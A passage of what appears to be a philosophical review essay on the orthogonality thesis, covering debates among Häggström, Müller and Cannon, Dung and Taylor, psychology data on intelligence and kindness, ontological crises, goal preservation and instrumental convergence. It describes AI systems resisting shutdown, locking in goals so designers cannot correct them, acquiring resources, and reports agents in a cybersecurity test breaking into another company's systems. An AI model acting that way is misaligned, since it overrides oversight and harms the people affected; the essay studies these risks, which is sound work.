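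This evidence is weaker than it looks. Many of those scientists, including Einstein, were Jewish, so they had good reason to oppose the regime however well they reasoned about morality. Besides sharpening people's reasoning, education introduces them to other people's lives and to their teachers' values, and it can help someone who already cares about others to see what that requires. It could therefore improve people morally even if greater intelligence did not.

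In the usual story, a paperclip-making AI masters human moral philosophy to deceive people but never uses it to question its own goal. Aaronson's more modest claim, that this is possible but not trivial, is harder to dismiss.

### Müller and Cannon against Häggström

Müller and Cannon think the usual argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but each for a different kind of intelligence. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, like a human's but greater. The second premise is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't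 follow.

Müller and Cannon consider whether instrumental intelligence could be dangerous by itself. Chess programs play far better than people but are harmless because they consider only chess moves. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it would play better if it had more computing power and nobody could switch it off. This computer is dangerous because it can also consider its wider situation. Müller and Cannon ask why it would then think of killing everyone but not question whether winning at chess is worth it. They make the same point about an imaginary Go-playing machine. People who worry about AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but apparently not that keeping a promise is better than breaking one.

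Häggström replies that a superintelligent machine could certainly consider the idea that keeping a promise is better, but it might not accept it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström argues that for a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "better" simply means "leads to more wins". If keeping a promise would not affect the number of wins, the claim that keeping it is better is false for that machine.

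This works only if moral words get their meaning from the goals of whoever is using them, and a moral realist would deny that. Häggström therefore also considers a meaning that doesn't depend on the machine's goal. If "wrong" meant "forbidden by the Ten Commandments", the machine could agree that killing everyone is wrong, but it would have no reason to care, since its goal is to win at Go. To conclude that the machine would behave well, a realist also needs the claims about motivation.

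Müller and Cannon list four ways a superintelligent agent might fail to improve its goals. It might be unable to reflect on them, be able to reflect but not do so, reflect but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They consider all four implausible because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect, since it could do anything that people can. He also agrees that it would act on its goals, because he takes a goal to be whatever the machine acts to achieve. He is unsure how often it would reflect on its final goals, but he expects it to revise them very rarely, because it would judge any new goal by its current ones. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser would refuse to become benevolent for the same reason.

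The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow concern with paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier to do". He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable final goal, which his opponents doubt.

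That is a large concession. Häggström gives a good reason to think that an agent with a fixed final goal would keep it, but he doesn't show that highly intelligent agents would have fixed final goals, and most people don't seem to have them. He suggests that we change our minds about what to live for because we are confused about what we want, and that a machine that kept its goal might understand itself better. That may be true, but Müller and Cannon can explain these changes of mind as the result of intelligent reflection.

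Müller and Cannon are right that we can't define intelligence as skill at planning and then assume that a machine with all our abilities would never question its goals. But they go too far in concluding that there is no sound argument for existential risk. A risk requires only a real chance of disaster, and Häggström points out that being unsure about the Tall Order lowers that chance without removing it. Müller and Cannon themselves say they could be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating.

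They also briefly consider whether a machine might have moral insight but no moral motivation, and ask whether an AI without motivation would be dangerous at all. But a machine without moral motives can still be highly motivated by another goal, such as making paperclips.

### Dung on knowing without caring

Dung bases his defence of orthogonality on this distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation. He grants that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what people ought to do, and might write excellent papers on ethics. But if its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would have no reason to act on its conclusions. It could also be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it.

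He is responding to, among others, the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other, and points to evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If the two are closely connected, highly intelligent machines might by default become sensitive to moral considerations, and removing this sensitivity without damaging their other abilities might be hard.

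Dung's reply to Railton only partly succeeds. Dung explains how a machine that already wants nothing but paperclips could understand morality and ignore it, but Railton's claim is about how intelligent machines are likely to develop. If learning to predict and plan tended to produce concern for others, few highly intelligent machines would want nothing but paperclips. Dung acknowledges that this is compatible with Bostrom's thesis. The correlation we should expect depends a lot on whether Railton's "responsiveness" to moral features includes caring about them or only noticing them.

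One objection to Dung is that people do revise their final goals. He answers first that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Hunger strikers are hard to explain on this view, because they seem to put a cause above their need to eat. His second answer is that AI may be different from us, because its goals come from training and not from its own reasoning.

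Dung uses reinforcement learning to support the second answer. Designers can choose almost any reward, including a score in a video game, and the same methods will make a system good at earning it. Some systems have learned to move in circles forever because this earns points. Dung infers that the reward determines the goal and that skill develops separately. But we can't always identify a system's goal from its reward, as Langosco and colleagues found with their coin game. Dung also leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

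His treatment of internalism is more original. To make his task harder, he assumes a strong version, which holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Many internalists accept only a weaker version, which applies to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. On the strong version, a superintelligence that knew the moral truth would seemingly be motivated to act on it.

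Dung argues that this misunderstands internalism, using the case of the amoralist, a person (perhaps a professor of ethics) who understands moral theory very well but is completely unmoved by it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such people could exist. They say that when an amoralist calls killing wrong, it is not a genuine moral judgement, because it has no connection to the speaker's motives. By "wrong", the amoralist may mean something like "what other people call wrong". Dung does not find this comforting, because an AI could then say that killing is wrong and still turn everyone into paperclips, and a strong internalist would conclude only that its moral judgement was not sincere.

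Internalists can make the claim about motivation true by definition, but this makes the claim about discovery harder to defend. If knowing that killing is wrong includes being motivated not to kill, we can no longer assume that intelligence is enough to know it. However, some internalists think amoralists don't properly grasp moral concepts, and that looks like a failure of intelligence, which a superintelligence shouldn't have. Dung maintains that what the amoralist lacks is unrelated to intelligence. This is convincing if the amoralist lacks only motivation, but less so if the amoralist fails to understand something.

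Even if all four claims in the original argument were true, the resulting goals might not be good for us. Häggström discusses Bostrom's possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it would try to convert matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine would convert almost the whole accessible universe but leave the Milky Way for people and animals. A machine bound to do what was objectively best might have no reason to agree, in which case humanity would go extinct even though intelligence and morally correct goals were perfectly correlated.

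### What intelligence predicts in people

People vary in intelligence and in how much they care about others, so comparing them provides a rough test of the two claims about motivation. If more intelligent people understand morality better and reliably act on that understanding, they should be kinder on average. According to *Relationships between Personality and Cognitive Ability*, the psychologist Edward Thorndike expected a similar pattern, in which virtues and social skills would tend to go with cognitive ability.

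Stanek and Ones (2023) combined the results of a very large number of studies in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*. The table gives some of the correlations they found with general mental ability. The corrected figures adjust for imprecision in tests and questionnaires, which makes correlations look smaller than they are.

| Trait | Results combined | People | Correlation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
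| Agreeableness | 375 | 329,621 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Compassion | 17 | 357,568 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Tolerance | 37 | 18,214 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Cooperation | 22 | 9,513 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lack of aggression | 37 | 23,318 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Narcissism | 15 | 8,609 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Machiavellianism | 17 | 3,247 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Most of these figures are close to zero. Psychologists often study narcissism, Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people) and psychopathy together as the "dark" traits. More intelligent people seem to have about as much narcissism and Machiavellianism as anyone else.

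Compassion is the main exception, but its correlation with intelligence is still modest, at 0.26. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 58% of people with above-average intelligence will also be above average in compassion, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated, and the mutual information is about 0.05 bits. The compassion figure comes from only 17 results averaging about 21,000 people each, so a few very large samples probably dominate it. When Stanek and Ones left out their largest sample, Project Talent, most of their results hardly changed but some became weaker.

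The answer also depends on how researchers measure intelligence. Compassion has a corrected correlation of −0.07 with fluid ability, which is skill at solving unfamiliar problems. Its corrected correlation with inductive reasoning, the more specific skill of spotting patterns, is 0.13. Machiavellianism has the same corrected correlation with inductive reasoning, so people who are good at spotting patterns seem to be both very slightly more compassionate and very slightly more manipulative.

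Other research has found similar results. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research on reasoning and decisions, cites several studies that found little or no correlation between intelligence and agreeableness, including *Personality and intelligence* (2022), a separate meta-analysis covering 162,636 people. In Clearer Thinking's own data, intelligence had a correlation of 0.12 with agreeableness and the same with empathy. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* reports a correlation of −0.24 between intelligence and agreeableness, but this is a single study, and its measure of agreeableness partly measured low hostility and low paranoia.

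These numbers are evidence against the view that intelligence makes people kind, but they are not a decisive test of internalism. Almost every adult knows that it is wrong to steal or to hurt people for fun. If ordinary moral knowledge takes only modest intelligence, most people will have about the same amount of it, so extra intelligence will make little difference to their behaviour even if moral beliefs do motivate them.

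Psychopathy is a more direct test, because it separates knowledge from concern. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite research indicating that people with psychopathy can be highly intelligent and understand moral norms well without feeling any pull to follow them. This seems to conflict with the cognitive deficits that Railton mentions, but there may be deficits on average and still many individuals without them. Those individuals are enough to show that someone can know moral norms and not care about them. An average deficit would still be a correlation between intelligence and moral concern, but it wouldn't show whether poor reasoning causes the lack of concern or something else causes both.

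### Good behaviour and good motives

People with higher intelligence scores are less likely to have criminal convictions. Convictions are evidence of what people do, rather than how they answer a questionnaire, but the lower rate may not reflect better morals. More intelligent people may be better at avoiding arrest, and they tend to stay in school longer and earn more, which gives them less need to steal and more to lose if they are caught.

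Some of the link between intelligence and lower crime is confounding. Rich parents may improve both a child's test scores and the child's chances of staying out of trouble. But income may also be part of how intelligence reduces crime. If clever people steal less because they have well-paid jobs, their intelligence has made them more law-abiding by changing their circumstances, not their values. Adjusting for income would remove this effect, but without that adjustment a researcher might mistake it for moral improvement. A machine doesn't depend on a salary, so it would be unwise to expect the same effect in one.

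Cooperation raises the same difficulty. A selfish person who thinks ahead may cooperate with someone they deal with repeatedly, because they would end up worse off in the long run if they cheated. Greater intelligence could therefore make people behave better without changing their final goals. An agent powerful enough to cheat without consequences would lose this reason to cooperate. Questionnaires measure motives more directly, but they rely on people's descriptions of themselves, and an intelligent person may find it easier to recognise the flattering answer.

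All of this evidence also comes from Bostrom's small cluster of human minds, most of which have some capacity for sympathy whatever their test scores. So the small positive correlation with compassion doesn't justify expecting intelligent machines to be kind. The correlations near zero also don't rule out an effect that appears only far above the human range.

### Why the idea is so persuasive

In nine experiments with nearly 4,000 participants, mostly in Britain, Myers and Everett tested whether people expect intelligence and morality to go together. In the main experiments, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI and rated how moral they expected him or it to be. Participants gave higher morality ratings when the description said that Tom or OmegaAI was highly intelligent.

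Participants might have meant only that an intelligent agent would understand moral rules better, which would be reasonable. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and treat them fairly. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

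In one of these experiments, participants rated the moral competence and motivation of Tom or OmegaAI, read that a breakthrough had made him or it vastly more intelligent, and then rated him or it again. On a seven-point scale, expected moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for Tom and by nearly the same amount for OmegaAI. Expected moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and about 1.75 for OmegaAI. Participants therefore expected intelligence to improve the AI's motives more than the man's, although there is better reason to expect such a connection in humans, who evolved to depend on one another. This difference is less certain than the general pattern, because in a later experiment that asked directly how much each quality would change, participants expected about the same improvement in motivation for both.

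In that later experiment, participants expected greater intelligence to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous, so they were not simply assuming that everything would get better. Across the nine experiments, the results on danger were mixed. Some participants may have assumed that an AI's developers would take care to make it ethical. But the descriptions mentioned only a gain in intelligence, and participants made the same inference about Tom, who had taken a pill.

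These experiments don't show what a superintelligent machine would want, because they measured only what people expect. But they are a reason for doubt when it seems obvious that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good. Participants expected the same of Tom, yet among real people intelligence is almost uncorrelated with agreeableness or cooperation.

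## How better reasoning could change an agent's goals

Learning and reasoning could change what an agent wants even if there are no moral truths to discover. For example, someone who lives to please the spirits of the forest will need another purpose if they come to believe that there are no spirits, which is a belief about what exists rather than about right and wrong.

In 2024 Jessica Taylor used changes of this kind to argue that greater intelligence tends to change agents' goals without making them all the same. She calls this the obliqueness thesis. It rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, which she calls the "Diagonality Thesis", that increasingly intelligent agents all approach the same final goal.

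If we weight designs by code length, strong orthogonality implies that the mutual information between intelligence and goals is zero. Diagonality implies that uncertainty about agents' goals falls towards zero as intelligence rises. Obliqueness covers the very wide range in between. Taylor guesses that goals are about three degrees away from the diagonal, but she admits that it is unclear what this number measures.

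Goals could also change a lot without becoming correlated with intelligence. Suppose half of all unintelligent agents want A and half want B, and that becoming intelligent makes every agent switch to the other goal. The intelligent agents are still split evenly, so an agent's intelligence gives no information about its goal. A correlation requires reasoning to favour some goals over others.

Taylor argues briefly against diagonality. The standard theory of an ideally rational agent doesn't specify its starting beliefs or utility function, so two ideal agents could want different things, and a machine that wants only paperclips seems coherent. She also gives several arguments against strong orthogonality.

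### Pressure towards consistent preferences

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. It has an apple, and it pays a trader a penny to swap the apple for a cherry. It then pays a penny to swap the cherry for a banana, and another to swap the banana for an apple. It has an apple again but is three pence poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Taylor argues that limited agents can't avoid such inconsistencies entirely. If outcomes can differ in 30 yes-or-no respects, there are over a billion possible outcomes, and an agent that can't think through them all has to rely on shortcuts that will sometimes conflict. A more intelligent agent is better at noticing these conflicts, and it has a reason to remove them if others can exploit them. Highly intelligent agents should therefore tend to have more consistent preferences than weak ones.

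Better reasoning may not change every agent's goals. An agent that only counts paperclips ranks every outcome consistently without comparing them in pairs, although it may be bad at working out which action will produce the most paperclips. An agent with inconsistent preferences may never meet anyone who exploits them, or may learn to stop trading.

Even if Taylor is right about this tendency, consistency concerns the form of an agent's preferences and not their content. Suppose every agent has a definite preference between any two of ten options. There are 45 pairs, and so 2^45 (about 35 trillion) possible patterns of preference, but only 3,628,800 of them are consistent rankings. If all patterns were equally common among weak agents, and all rankings equally common among strong ones, uncertainty about an agent's preferences would fall from 45 bits for a weak agent to about 22 for a strong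 one. That would be a large convergence in form, but each option would still come first in a tenth of the rankings, so knowing that an agent was intelligent wouldn't help anyone guess which option it liked best.

The fruit trader could become consistent by reversing any one of its three preferences. Its favourite would then be apples, bananas or cherries, depending on which preference it reversed.

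Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) weaken the argument further in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They point out that for any rule of behaviour, some utility function assigns the maximum value when the agent's latest action follows the rule and zero otherwise. An agent that keeps paying for the same apple is maximising such a function. Consistency therefore rules out no behaviour unless we limit what goals can be about, for instance to fruit and money. It also follows that, if larger language models had more consistent preferences, we couldn't infer from this alone that they wanted the same things.

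Taylor has a more detailed model of how goals might shift without converging. Logical induction is an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Many small programs bet on the statements, a theorem prover settles the bets, and the market prices serve as probabilities. Some statements can never be proved or refuted, and their probabilities can end up at different values as long as they fit with all the others. Taylor suggests letting some of the symbols in the statements stand for how good outcomes are. An agent's judgements about what is good would then shift as it thought, but such agents would not all reach the same answer.

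This shows that goals can be revised gradually without converging. But the agent in the model stores its goals as estimates that it can revise with further thought, and an agent whose goal was a fixed formula for counting paperclips would have nothing to revise.

### Goals that depend on old concepts

An agent has to describe its goal using some set of concepts, called its ontology, and learning can replace those concepts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine that knows only classical physics and has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so its goal may not be well defined in its new ontology. De Blanc calls this problem an ontological crisis.

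The same thing could happen to a machine that wants paperclips. Suppose it learned the concept from a million ordinary ones, each weighing a gram, made of steel and used in offices. It now has a tonne of steel and much better technology, and its concept could develop in at least three ways:

- If a paperclip is an object of a certain size and shape, the machine can make a million of them.
- If only the shape matters, it can make clips weighing a millionth of a gram, and will have a million million.
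- If a paperclip has to hold paper, it needs to make paper too.

All three definitions fit the original examples equally well. Only a powerful machine has to choose between them, and they lead to very different plans.

De Blanc tries to solve the problem by translating states in the agent's new model into states in its old one, so that the agent can give each new state the utility of its old counterpart. He looks for the translations, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. In his test case, an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor thinks the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. His program matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and splits the new middle position about equally between the old corridor's two middle positions. The agent still wants to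 stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third position from the left, the translation would send it to the fourth, because the fourth is next to the right-hand end. Someone who cared about being third would call this a mistake. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes a different solution, in which the designer writes a specification that will pick out the right objects in whatever model the agent eventually learns. This is sensible, but it helps only if the specification covers the doubtful cases. For example, defining a paperclip as "bent steel wire that can hold paper" doesn't settle whether the paper has to exist.

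Taylor concludes that an agent's goals depend on its intelligence through the concepts it uses. She suspects that paperclips seem most important to minds of roughly human ability and would look like an odd category to much more intelligent ones. Critics reply that nobody has shown that translating goals into new concepts is an unsolvable problem, and that past failures to solve it are weak evidence that it is. Taylor answers that new theories in physics rarely just add detail to old ones. Fitting them together requires some stretching, and choosing the "smallest" stretch seems to her to be a matter of preference, not rationality.

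Many goals survive a change of theory fairly well. Physicists who accept quantum mechanics still heat their houses, because temperature has a place in quantum physics too. An agent could also decide that it still cares about an odd category. The argument is more convincing about which goals an agent can have at all. An animal that can't do mathematics can't value mathematical beauty, and a good chemist can't devote a career to collecting phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought was released by burning things. More intelligent agents would gain some possible goals and lose others, so we should expect some correlation between intelligence and goals, but not necessarily convergence. Agents that began with the same vague goal could also refine it differently, which would make goals more varied.

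### Noticing symmetries

Taylor also argues that thinking leads agents to notice symmetries, cases where swapping one thing for another makes no relevant difference. Suppose you want to survive and believe this requires keeping the same atoms. You then learn that physics doesn't distinguish between two carbon atoms in the same state, so swapping one in your body for another would leave your body identical. Your attachment to the original atoms now seems arbitrary, and you may start to care about how your atoms are arranged instead. Taylor gives other examples, including people so cautious about bets that their choices imply an implausible utility function. She thinks people who have thought a lot about such questions are more likely to accept the unintuitive answers.

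Noticing a symmetry isn't enough to change a goal. Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays may notice that pain on a Tuesday is like pain on any other day, but to change his goal he would also have to care about treating similar cases alike. Many of the people who have thought most about personal identity have read the same books, so their agreement may not come only from reasoning.

Another reply is that your final goal in the atoms example never changed. You always wanted to survive but were wrong about what survival required. Taylor doubts that learning facts can explain all such changes while the underlying values stay constant. The betting example supports her doubt better than the atoms example does, because someone can decide to be less cautious without learning anything new about the bets.

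Even an agent that respected every symmetry could have almost any goal. A paperclip maximiser would value identical paperclips in London and Tokyo equally, and a staple maximiser would do the same with staples. Symmetry would exclude arbitrary goals, such as wanting only paperclips made on Tuesdays, so agents' goals would converge somewhat, but most of their variety would remain.

### Exchanging beliefs for goals

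The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the usual model of a rational agent, in which the agent's probabilities change with evidence and a separate set of "intrinsic" utilities represents what it ultimately cares about. Taylor questions this separation because an agent's beliefs and goals can change together without changing anything it does.

Let P(w) be the probability that the agent gives to a possible world w, and U(a, w) the utility of taking action a in that world. We assume that the action doesn't affect which world is the real one. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

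Σ P(w) U(a, w)

Now pick any statement e about the world, and build a second agent as follows:

1. Double the probability of every world where e is true, then divide all the probabilities by Z = 1 + P(e), so that they add up to one again.
2. Halve all the utilities in worlds where e is true.

In a world where e is true, the second agent multiplies 2P(w)/Z by U(a, w)/2, and the twos cancel. In a world where e is false, it multiplies P(w)/Z by U(a, w). Both products equal P(w)U(a, w)/Z, so the second agent's expected utility is

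Σ P′(w) U′(a, w) = (1/Z) Σ P(w) U(a, w)

Z is the same for every action, so the two agents rank all actions in the same order. In this invented example, e is the statement that it will rain:

| | Rain | No rain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's probabilities | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| Take umbrella | 8 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Second agent's probabilities | 0.40 | 0.60 | |
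| Take umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |

Two agents each take an umbrella. One thinks rain is unlikely but cares a lot about staying dry, while the other thinks rain is more likely but cares less about staying dry.

This works only if utility can depend on the world as well as on the outcome. Suppose e is the claim that a coin has landed heads in another country, and the only outcome that matters is staying dry. The second agent must value staying dry half as much if the coin landed heads. If its utility function can depend only on whether it stays dry, no such agent exists.

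Abram Demski's *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* describes a more general version. Demski multiplies each event's probability by its expected utility and plots the product against the probability. Rotating the diagram changes the probabilities and utilities but not the choices. In his example, a traveller has to take the left or the right path without knowing which of two worlds he is in. After a 30-degree rotation, his choice of path counts as evidence about which world he is in, which is very odd, but he still goes left. Some readers thought this was only a mathematical trick. Another pointed out that traders use something similar when they price contracts with adjusted probabilities that already include attitudes to risk.

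The result shows that we can't always work out an agent's beliefs and goals from its choices alone. The agent could still store the two separately. For example, two programs could each keep beliefs in one file and goals in another, and make the same choices even though the contents of their files differ.

It also doesn't follow that learning changes goals. Suppose both agents in the table see a weather forecast and update their probabilities in the standard way. The second agent's probabilities still contain the extra factor of two, which its halved utilities still cancel, so the two agents keep making the same choices and neither has to change its utility function.

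This is a problem for the way Taylor uses the result. She argues that beliefs depend on intelligence, that beliefs and goals are interchangeable, and that goals therefore probably depend on intelligence too. But we can exchange only an agent's starting probabilities for its goals, and those probabilities might be as independent of intelligence as the goals are. Taylor anticipates this objection and considers the argument weaker than the one about consistency, although she doubts that any part of an agent's beliefs is fixed regardless of intelligence.

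### When an agent would protect its goals

An agent that foresees a change in its goals usually has a reason to prevent it, like Gandhi with the pill. Everitt and colleagues worked out when this argument, due to Omohundro, applies. They compare three agents that can rewrite themselves:

| Agent | Foresees how the change would affect its later actions | Judges the future by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
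| Hedonistic | Makes no difference | The goal it will have then | Adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | No | Its present goal | May change its goal by accident |
| Realistic | Yes | Its present goal | Makes only harmless changes |

Suppose a chess-playing machine finds a bug that would let it redefine its goal so that every result counts as a perfect score. A hedonistic machine would use the bug and stop caring about chess, while a realistic machine would leave its goal alone because it would see that changing it would lead to fewer wins. Even realistic agents can have reasons to change their goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* discusses one such case, in which an agent changes its goal so that others will trust it.

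Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer has the goal, so she stops. There seems to be no moment at which she fails to pursue a goal she has.

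A critic in an online discussion of the paper replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she wants the wall to be blue and knows this requires keeping her goal. Southan answers that a goal's failure needn't matter in a future where nobody has the goal. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and he finds it plausible that AI systems will protect their goals for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a related dispute about whether dropping a goal is as good a way to become coherent as taking the means to achieve it.

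The critic is right if Marian wants the wall to be blue regardless of what she wants tomorrow, but Southan and his co-authors are right if she only wants to act on whichever goals she has at the time. Means-end reasoning alone doesn't determine which kind of goal an agent will have. Even so, Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that rational agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards preserving them.

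An agent also needs to be competent to protect its goals. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices can each fall short of the best one by up to a small amount ε. Future benefits count for less by a factor of γ at each step. In the worst case, the loss an agent faces after t steps, compared with an agent that can't modify itself, is

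min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the most an agent could gain from any point onwards is 100. The possible loss starts at 0.01 and reaches 100 after about 920 steps. It grows because of discounting, which makes a loss of 80 that is 900 steps away count for less than 0.01 today. The agent may therefore accept a change to itself that ruins its distant future.

Agents that always choose the action they judge best do much better than agents that sometimes don't, even if their knowledge is imperfect. If its utility function is off by 0.01, such an agent could lose at most 2 out of 100, and this limit doesn't grow with time. This suggests that goals become more stable as agents get better at choosing. But these are worst cases, in which agents can rewrite themselves completely and nobody corrects them.

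These models assume that the agent has a definite utility function, which Taylor questions. The paperclip machine has a clear reason to refuse to become a thumbtack machine. But its present goal gives it no basis for choosing between defining paperclips by their shape and defining them by their ability to hold paper, because it has never distinguished the two. The fruit trader has a similar problem, since it can't become consistent without giving up something it now prefers. Goal preservation can therefore prevent large changes to a clear goal, but it gives little guidance about how to clarify a vague one.

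An agent may also start protecting its goal too early. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) considers an agent with an approximate utility function, which its designers intend it to improve as it learns more about the world. The agent might calculate that stopping the improvements would best satisfy its current approximation. Everitt and colleagues similarly expect that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns human values would want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

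The order of events could matter as much as intelligence. Suppose two identical machines have the same vague idea of a paperclip. Before it has ever thought about microscopic clips, one discovers that it can fix its goal permanently, and it fixes a definition that includes size. The other thinks about microscopic clips before making that discovery, and decides that only shape matters. Even if both later became equally intelligent, they would still have different goals.

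## Goals that help a system become or stay capable

A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will make more of them if it has plenty of steel and computing power and nobody can switch it off, however it defines "paperclip". A machine whose goal is to make staples would benefit from the same things. Intelligent agents might therefore share some goals even if their final goals differ, and the process that produces intelligent agents might favour those shared goals.

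### The same means for many ends

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) writes that a chess computer would try to stop people from switching it off because, once off, it could play no more chess. In an earlier paper, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems would also try to improve themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence. He lists survival, keeping the same final goal, better thinking, better technology and more resources as means that are useful for many final goals. These are only means, so a program that can copy itself might not protect the original as long as a copy with the same goal keeps running. Even a modest goal could lead to a lot of activity. An agent whose goal is to have exactly 32 paperclips could make them quickly and then keep checking the count with more and more equipment,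 if no other goal gives it a reason to stop.

Behaviour can converge in this way without final goals becoming any less varied. Suppose there are equal numbers of weak and strong machines, and in each group a quarter have the final goal of making paperclips, a quarter making staples, a quarter computing digits of pi and a quarter counting grains of sand. The weak machines start working on their final goals immediately, while the strong machines all acquire computers first.

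| | Uncertainty about first action | Uncertainty about final goal |
|---|---|---|
| Weak machines | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Strong machines | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Intelligence has one bit of mutual information with behaviour and none with final goals. An observer could infer a weak machine's final goals from its behaviour, but could not do this for a strong machine, at least until it had enough computers.

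It isn't clear how far behaviour would converge. Gallow concludes that we shouldn't give better than even odds that an agent with random desires would promote its own survival or acquire resources. A critic replied that his models leave out the relevant kind of action, because the point of resources is to put an agent in a better position later. This criticism seems right about one-off choices, where there is no "later". More intelligence also isn't always worth having. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

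Some AI systems already seek general-purpose advantages. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on an incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Cotra, who worked on the investigation, said in an interview that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access, often reasoning that it might be generally useful to the group. This is good evidence that agents will pursue broadly useful means without being told to. It is weaker evidence that agents with different final goals would behave alike, because these agents all came from one company and were taking the same kind of test.

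### When a means becomes an end

The philosopher Nick Land makes a much stronger claim. *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a 2017 post on Malcolm Pollack's blog, quotes him: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." On this view, every final goal in nature began as a means to something else and came to be pursued for its own sake. Eating helps animals to reproduce, for example, but animals now want food even when they are not about to reproduce. Land concludes that Omohundro's drives are the only real purposes, and that the most important is the drive to become more intelligent.

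Pollack finds the historical claim plausible but doesn't accept the conclusion. If nature contains no higher purpose, he says, he is free to choose his own goals, and he would choose human ones. Land's history is also a reason to expect final goals to vary. Evolution selected only for reproductive success, yet it produced animals that want food, sex, warmth, status and company. Pursuing one of these goals can even work against reproduction, as when people have sex using contraception. Nothing in this history implies that intelligence will become everybody's final goal.

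*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, turns Land's view into a prediction about competition. The author accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, but doubts that a system would keep such a simple goal while it repeatedly improved itself and competed with others. It would have to keep the idea of a paperclip meaningful through every change in its concepts, and keep caring about paperclips after learning that this goal was an accident of training. It would also have to refuse changes that would make it more adaptable. The author expects these demands to put the system at a disadvantage, and thinks systems that value intelligence and keeping their options open for their own sake would win because they don't face them.

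In Land's version of the Gandhi example, which supports part of this argument, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't predict. Suppose a similar pill would make a paperclip maximiser ten times as productive but leave only a 50% chance that it still wanted paperclips. The expected number of paperclips would rise fivefold, so it should take the pill. After ten such pills, it would have about one chance in a thousand of still wanting paperclips. An agent can therefore have a good reason, by its own standards, to risk losing its goal. But the example doesn't show what the agent would want instead, and that need not be intelligence.

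### What competition would select for

Suppose two machines can each double their resources every year by reinvesting everything. One values growth for its own sake, and the other wants paperclips. If the paperclip machine spends 1% of its resources on paperclips every year, it will have about 37% of its rival's resources after 100 years, and less than 1% after 500.

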